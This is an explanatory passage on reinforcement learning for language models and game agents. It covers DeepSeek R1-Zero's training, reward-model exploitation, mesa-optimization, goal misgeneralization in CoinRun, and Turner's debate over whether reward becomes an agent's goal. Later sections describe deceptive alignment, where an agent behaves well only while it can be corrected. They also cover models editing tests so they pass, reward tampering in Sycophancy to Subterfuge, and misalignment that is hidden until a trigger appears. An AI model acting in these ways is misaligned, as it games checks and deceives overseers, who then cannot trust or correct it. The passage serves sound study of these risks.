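$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison.

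GRPO then limits the size of each update in the same way as PPO. PPO uses a value function as the baseline, which for a language model usually means training a second network of about the same size. This network also has to predict from a partial answer whether the final result will be correct, which is difficult when the model may still correct an earlier mistake. GRPO avoids both problems by using the group's average reward as the baseline.

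DeepSeek kept a drift penalty but made it much looser by replacing the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 training steps. The penalty discouraged sudden changes, but the model could move far from its starting point over 10,400 steps.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common result from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, an early commentary, gives 71.0% for single attempts. The answers also became longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence that the model had learned to check its work without anyone showing it how.

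| Part of the template | DeepMind's Atari agent | InstructGPT | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A joystick move that affects what happens next | One answer to a request | One answer after a long stretch of reasoning |
| Reward | The game's score | A model of contractors' rankings | Automatic checks of the result and format |
| Experience | Play in an emulator | Answers to customers' requests | About 5.3 million answers to questions with known solutions |
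| Starting point | Random parameters | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base |

### Why R1-Zero did not start from zero

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random parameters. R1-Zero instead began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

That text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, and that RL could then identify the good ones. The habit of checking one's work, which became common during training, was therefore probably already in the pretraining text.

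Pretraining solves the exploration problem that made Montezuma's Revenge so difficult. If the pretrained model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.844^{16}$, or about 93%. A network with random parameters would write meaningless strings of tokens, and all 16 attempts would almost certainly receive no reward. In Go, even a game between two random players has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game.

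The strength of the pretrained model also matters. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), smaller models did better when they imitated a large model's reasoning than when DeepSeek applied the same RL to them directly.

RL also used far less data than pretraining. R1-Zero generated 512 answers at each training step, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the limit, the total would have been about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the text used in pretraining. This compares only amounts of text, and a token takes more computation when the model has to generate it before learning from it. Still, R1-Zero was very different from AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely from its own games.

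R1-Zero is good evidence that reward can greatly improve a pretrained model without human examples of how to reason, but it provides little evidence about whether reward could replace pretraining.

### Where the reward is still missing

R1-Zero was strong at mathematics but poor at many ordinary tasks. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions about format. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 83.3% on that test after a much longer training process. DeepSeek trained it first on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then with RL, then on about 800,000 more examples, and finally with RL that combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 therefore had much in common with InstructGPT.

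Contractors compared the answers for InstructGPT, whereas DeepSeek's earlier model V3 compared them for R1's helpfulness reward. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and used them to train the reward model to predict V3's preferences.

The model soon learned to exploit the helpfulness reward. As that reward rose, the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek responded by using the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. It had avoided reward models for mathematics and code because it had found that models tend to exploit them during long training runs. Ibarz and colleagues had observed the same failure in Atari games in 2018, and it had now appeared in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

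Automatic checks are harder to fool, but they still have loopholes. A model that can edit the tests for its code can get full reward by making them always pass. A checker that tests only the final result also rewards correct answers reached through bad reasoning. The models in Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the boat race, for example, exploited a reward defined by an exact rule.

The need for reliable checks also restricts what a model can practise, and most tasks that lacked a reward in 2017 still lack a good one. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they are hard to check automatically. It did little RL on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is hard to construct for writing. For such tasks, they relied on human-annotated examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps.

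Proofs are a partial exception. A program can check every step of a proof that a model writes in a formal language. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls DeepMind's AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's RL and search, and together with a geometry program it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

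### What the researchers of the game years now expect

In a March 2026 post celebrating the tenth anniversary of the match against Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis says that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model, use some of the techniques DeepMind developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero to help them reason. This confirms that RL has a place in the training of a leading model in 2026, but he doesn't say how much of the training is RL. The anniversary also gives him a reason to emphasise the connection.

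Hassabis expects AGI to need a combination of Gemini's model of the world, AlphaGo's methods of search and planning, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. In this plan, pretraining Gemini on text, sound, images, video and code supplies the knowledge that AlphaZero had to gain by playing. Hassabis once doubted that a system could learn enough from words alone, and he still thinks a general AI has to understand the physical world. His standard for creativity is inventing a game as deep as Go, which he considers a higher bar than AlphaGo's famous 37th move.

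In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the field's emphasis on games a misstep, including at OpenAI. He had worked on Universe, a project in which agents tried to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He thinks it came far too early, because an agent that clicks at random hardly ever earns a reward. Researchers now build such agents on top of language models, which already contain knowledge of what web pages are for.

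The results from R1-Zero support Karpathy's view of the order in which to do things, but his criticism is less convincing as a judgement on the whole period. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, which the Dota team had shown could work at a very large scale, and with a reward model, which came from experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers used games in developing both, though they might have developed them without games.

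David Silver and Richard Sutton think the field has moved too far from RL. In "The Era of Experience" (2025), published four years after "Reward is enough", they predict that new agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". Human data can teach a system what people already know, but Silver and Sutton expect further progress to come from agents that act in the world for long periods and learn from the results. They argue that RLHF discarded much of what made RL powerful, because human judgements replaced value functions and knowledge from human text reduced the need to explore or to build a model of the world. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

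Silver and Sutton also propose that an agent's rewards could come from measurements of what happens after it acts, instead of from people judging an answer before anyone has tried it. Someone who wants to get fitter might have an agent that learns from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The person would say whether they were satisfied, and the system would use that to adjust how much each measurement counts. If an agent began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did serious harm.

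Rewarding measured outcomes answers one objection to RLHF, that people may approve of bad advice. For example, a heart-rate monitor can record the effect of a fitness plan that a person would otherwise judge only by reading it. But each measurement is still a proxy for the intended outcome, and a bad one can be worse than no measurement.

Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on the safety of RL agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but objects that they have no workable plan for making such an agent safe. An agent capable enough to act on its own plans might find that the surest way to improve someone's fitness figures is to force them to exercise. Changing how much each figure counts toward the reward doesn't help if every combination of the available measurements would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. Rewarding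 the agent for the user's approval is no safer, because it can get that approval by deception or pressure.

Researchers can correct a reward when they see it go wrong, as OpenAI could have done with the boat in CoastRunners. Companies also have a commercial reason to do this, because customers don't want a model that cheats. Byrnes accepts that this works for current systems and expects it to keep working for a while, but he thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and treat it as an obstacle to its plans. Such an agent could behave well only while people were still able to change it.

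Byrnes also thinks people are too reassured by how language models behave. In his view, a language model is usually considerate because it has learned to imitate human writing, and RL has so far changed this only a little. An agent that learned almost everything from reward would have no such starting point. Rewarding it only for short-term results would reduce the danger but also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main advantages of their approach. Byrnes believes a suitable reward function probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, but he says nobody, including him, knows how to write it.

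## Whether training on a reward gives an agent that reward as its goal

Even if somebody finds the reward function that Byrnes thinks probably exists, an agent trained on it might pursue something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of this objection. Training selects networks whose behaviour scores well, and a network with a different goal can sometimes score just as well.

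### Two goals with the same score

The argument concerns what Hubinger and colleagues call optimizers, systems that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. Something can serve a purpose without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it doesn't search for anything.

The training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its target the base objective, which in RL is usually the expected return. If the trained network also searches for good plans, they call the network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*) and the target of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers choose only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good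 scores in training.

Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Suppose it trains on 1,000 mazes, each with one door and nothing else red, and earns 1 point per door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would take the same actions and both score 1,000, so their scores can't distinguish them. Now suppose the doors are blue and each maze contains a red chair. The first agent still earns a point in every maze. The reward function still correctly rewards reaching doors, but the second agent walks to the chairs as skilfully as it used to walk to the doors, and earns nothing.

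Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate outer alignment, which means making the base objective match what people want, from inner alignment, which means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Reward learning mostly addresses outer alignment.

Adding blue doors to the training mazes would help with this confusion, but some wrong goals survive training even when the data could rule them out. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is the light, so both earn the same reward and training doesn't correct the wrong goal.

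An agent may also need less computation to pursue a goal that differs from its reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes, which is what evolution selects for. To decide to avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain would decide much faster. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy, but the same advantage could apply to a network with limited computing power.

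### Whether a network would learn to search, and to pretend

All this assumes that training produces a network that itself searches, which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer. In 2019 they had no clear example of one, and they thought existing systems did not produce dangerous ones. They expected mesa-optimizers to appear later because search adapts to new situations, while fixed habits have to be learned for each one.

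They express this in a simple model. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, and each requires a different policy. Training can apply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a network that does $x$ bits of its own searching in each situation uses up $f(x)$ of them, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

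If $P = 10{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, then with 20 situations the best choice is $x = 10$, which gives each situation $495 + 10 = 505$ bits, hardly better than the 500 available without search. With 200 situations, the best choice is $x = 100$. All the training then goes into building the search, and each situation gets 100 bits instead of 50. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications. If it is roughly right, though, varied training helps to rule out wrong goals but also makes a network more likely to search for ways to achieve whatever goal it has.

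A mesa-optimizer might score well because it can detect that it is in training, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Suppose a robot earns reward for reaching corner A of a room, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B on the remaining runs, it reaches B three times. The robot therefore does best by its own objective if it goes to A until training ends.

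For an agent to pursue the reward in training only to protect a different goal, it must care about what happens after its parameters change, know what training selects for, and expect the selection to end. Hubinger and colleagues thought the first condition was most likely if the task required planning across episodes. Games played as separate episodes give an agent little reason to care about anything beyond the current episode.

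### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a game Cobbe and colleagues designed to test whether agents can handle new levels. The agent starts at the left, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

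The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it encountered a wide variety of obstacles. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different objective.

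They found similar behaviour in three other tasks:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless |

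The coin result is easy to exaggerate, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran past the coin when it was out of the way, and its slightly higher rate could simply mean that it was better at staying alive.

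Langosco and colleagues also tested where the agent was heading by letting it pass through the wall at the end. It kept going right in all 114 cases. But the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and adding a coin made no noticeable difference to them. One training run on one reward had produced a policy that went right and a value function that favoured the wall, and neither favoured the coin.

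Randomising the coin's position in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere after training with coins in the last fifth of the level. The maze agent, however, kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

A habit of moving right may not count as a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether an agent's path is easier to predict by assuming that the agent seeks some goal or that it has fixed reactions to what it sees. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. The test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, but only about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The test is impractical for complicated systems, and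 Langosco and colleagues do not claim that the CoinRun agent searches internally. Their experiment supports Hubinger's point about equal scores but leaves open whether networks become mesa-optimizers.

### What a reward does to a policy

Hubinger and colleagues allowed that training could produce agents that pursue reward. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argued that it was unlikely to. Turner, who had written his doctoral thesis on RL theory, thought many researchers had mistaken the purpose of the algorithm for the purpose of the agent.

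Turner's argument that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" is clearest for a policy trained by policy gradients. In the earlier example of a fork in a maze, the return of 9.1 determined how far the parameter moved, and the left turn became more likely. But the policy's only input was its view of the fork, so it never observed the return.

He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is probably processing information about the rubbish, its gripper and the bin, so the reward strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If a robot that aims to collect rubbish later discovers what the button does, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and less rubbish would reach the bin.

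Turner rejects the usual objection that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. He answers that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only from reaching a red goal, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that some RL algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every situation. Real agents never do this, just as most people never try cocaine to find out how rewarding it is.

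Turner's answers show that RL does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but they are weaker evidence that it won't happen. He acknowledges that if an agent is trained on many unrelated tasks, all of them might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while thoughts about rubbish would help with only one. He also thinks some people care about reward for its own sake. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, such as PPO.

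### AlphaZero's search

That limit excludes some of the most famous game-playing systems of the period. DQN chose the action with the highest estimated return, and AlphaZero looked ahead for moves likely to win. Researchers thinking of these programs had good reason to picture an advanced agent as a reward maximiser.

Gwern Branwen used AlphaZero as a counterexample to Turner. With enough simulations, its tree search would reach the ends of all possible games, where the rules determine the result, so errors in the network's estimates would eventually stop affecting its choice of move. On this view, the network only stores a shortcut for the search. Gwern pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if this makes the win safer, because their search counts wins and ignores the margin. A program that had only learned to value capturing pieces wouldn't do this.

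Turner replied that AlphaZero's search mostly relies on estimates from its network, which had learned them from past rewards. Those estimates might track something that used to accompany winning. He would have agreed with Gwern if most of the program's strength came from searching on the reward directly. The disagreement later prompted *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a forum post asking for proofs or experiments showing which RL algorithms target reward.

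Turner's description fits AlphaZero as it played, though Gwern is right about unlimited search. AlphaZero could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations in chess in its minute per move. The attacks on KataGo, which uses the same kind of search, show that search does not always correct the network's errors in time.

The dispute is also partly about definitions. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably take reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. AlphaZero never faces this choice, because its search considers only legal moves and winning earns the reward. AlphaZero does maximise an estimate of winning, which is much closer to pursuing its reward than anything the CoinRun agent did.

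Designers who build a search into an agent can train the search's objective directly instead of hoping that the right one emerges inside a network. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that a learned objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. If someone had added a search to the CoinRun agent and used the agent's value function to judge positions, the agent would probably have planned efficient routes to the wall.

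### Models that already know what reward is

A pretrained language model has learned about RL from text before its own RL begins. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) he withdrew one of his arguments because of it. He had assumed that an agent would develop other goals before it had a concept of reward, as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. A language model already has the concept when RL begins, so RL could strengthen thoughts about reward immediately. Its pretraining text may also include claims that clever AIs always seek reward, and the model may behave accordingly.

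Turner still thinks the evidence supports his view. A language model that writes the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem is reward hacking, but this doesn't show that reward is its goal. A better test is whether a model will change the reward itself. He cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%.

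The low figure counts against a strong general tendency to tamper with rewards. It does not show why the model behaved as it did in the other cases, because a model whose goal is reward and a model whose goal is to finish the task will usually act alike. Turner accepts this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else. He has said that a system would prove him wrong if, after ordinary RL and with no instruction to maximise reward, it interfered with its reward signal in over 70% of cases across varied tasks instead of completing the task.

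Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much. One described OpenAI's o3 as wanting to "solve the task" in a sense that is closer to the reward than to what people intended and can include tampering with tests. Another thought this weaker reward-seeking was practically the same as the strong kind, except in the rare case where a model can overwrite its reward value. A third replied that developers would have to plan differently for a model that truly sought reward, because they could worry less about inner alignment but would need to concentrate on protecting the reward.

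On present evidence, a language model trained with RL is harder to classify than either of the game-playing agents. It can represent the reward, which a policy trained from scratch on CoinRun presumably cannot. But unlike DeepMind's AlphaZero, it has no built-in search that maximises the reward.

### When reward hacking spreads

If reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, then rewarding a model for cheating on a programming test might teach it only a trick that works on that test, or it might make the model more likely to cheat in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to misbehaviour in unrelated situations.

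*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers, reports that reward hacking led to wider misbehaviour in the kind of RL the company uses for its own models. *School of Reward Hacks* reports that even hacking harmless tasks can have this effect. A reward for passing tests does not increase when the model misbehaves elsewhere, so the wider misbehaviour must come from how the network generalises, as it did when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

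One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, is to instruct the model during training to do the unwanted thing. The idea is that a model told to hack a test is following instructions by hacking it, so the reward is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to cheat. Developers then leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it rather than remove it, so that the model behaves well until something in its input triggers the old behaviour. A safety test without that trigger would miss the problem.

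### What a better reward can fix

A better reward would have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling. Better rewards would also close the loopholes that let language models learn to cheat, and so prevent any wider misbehaviour that grows out of the cheating. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes another fault in rewards. Reward functions, whether written by people or learned, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, OpenAI Five was rewarded for gold, which matters only because it helps a team win.

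In CoinRun, the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that hacks its reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Moving the coin in a few of the training levels made a difference, but doubling its value would not have.

Learning the reward from people could introduce the same mistake twice. Suppose contractors compared clips from the original levels, where the coin is always beside the wall. They would give the same answers whether they cared about the coin or the wall, so the reward model could learn either. The policy trained on that reward model could then make a similar mistake of its own. The comparisons would show which one the contractors cared about only if some clips showed the coin away from the wall. Somebody would have to think of separating them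 in advance, or people would have to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it met new situations.

If people kept judging clips of a deceptively aligned agent, they would not expose it, because it would behave as they prefer in every clip. Hubinger and colleagues suggested selecting networks partly by examining their inner workings, but in 2019 they considered the available tools far too limited for this.
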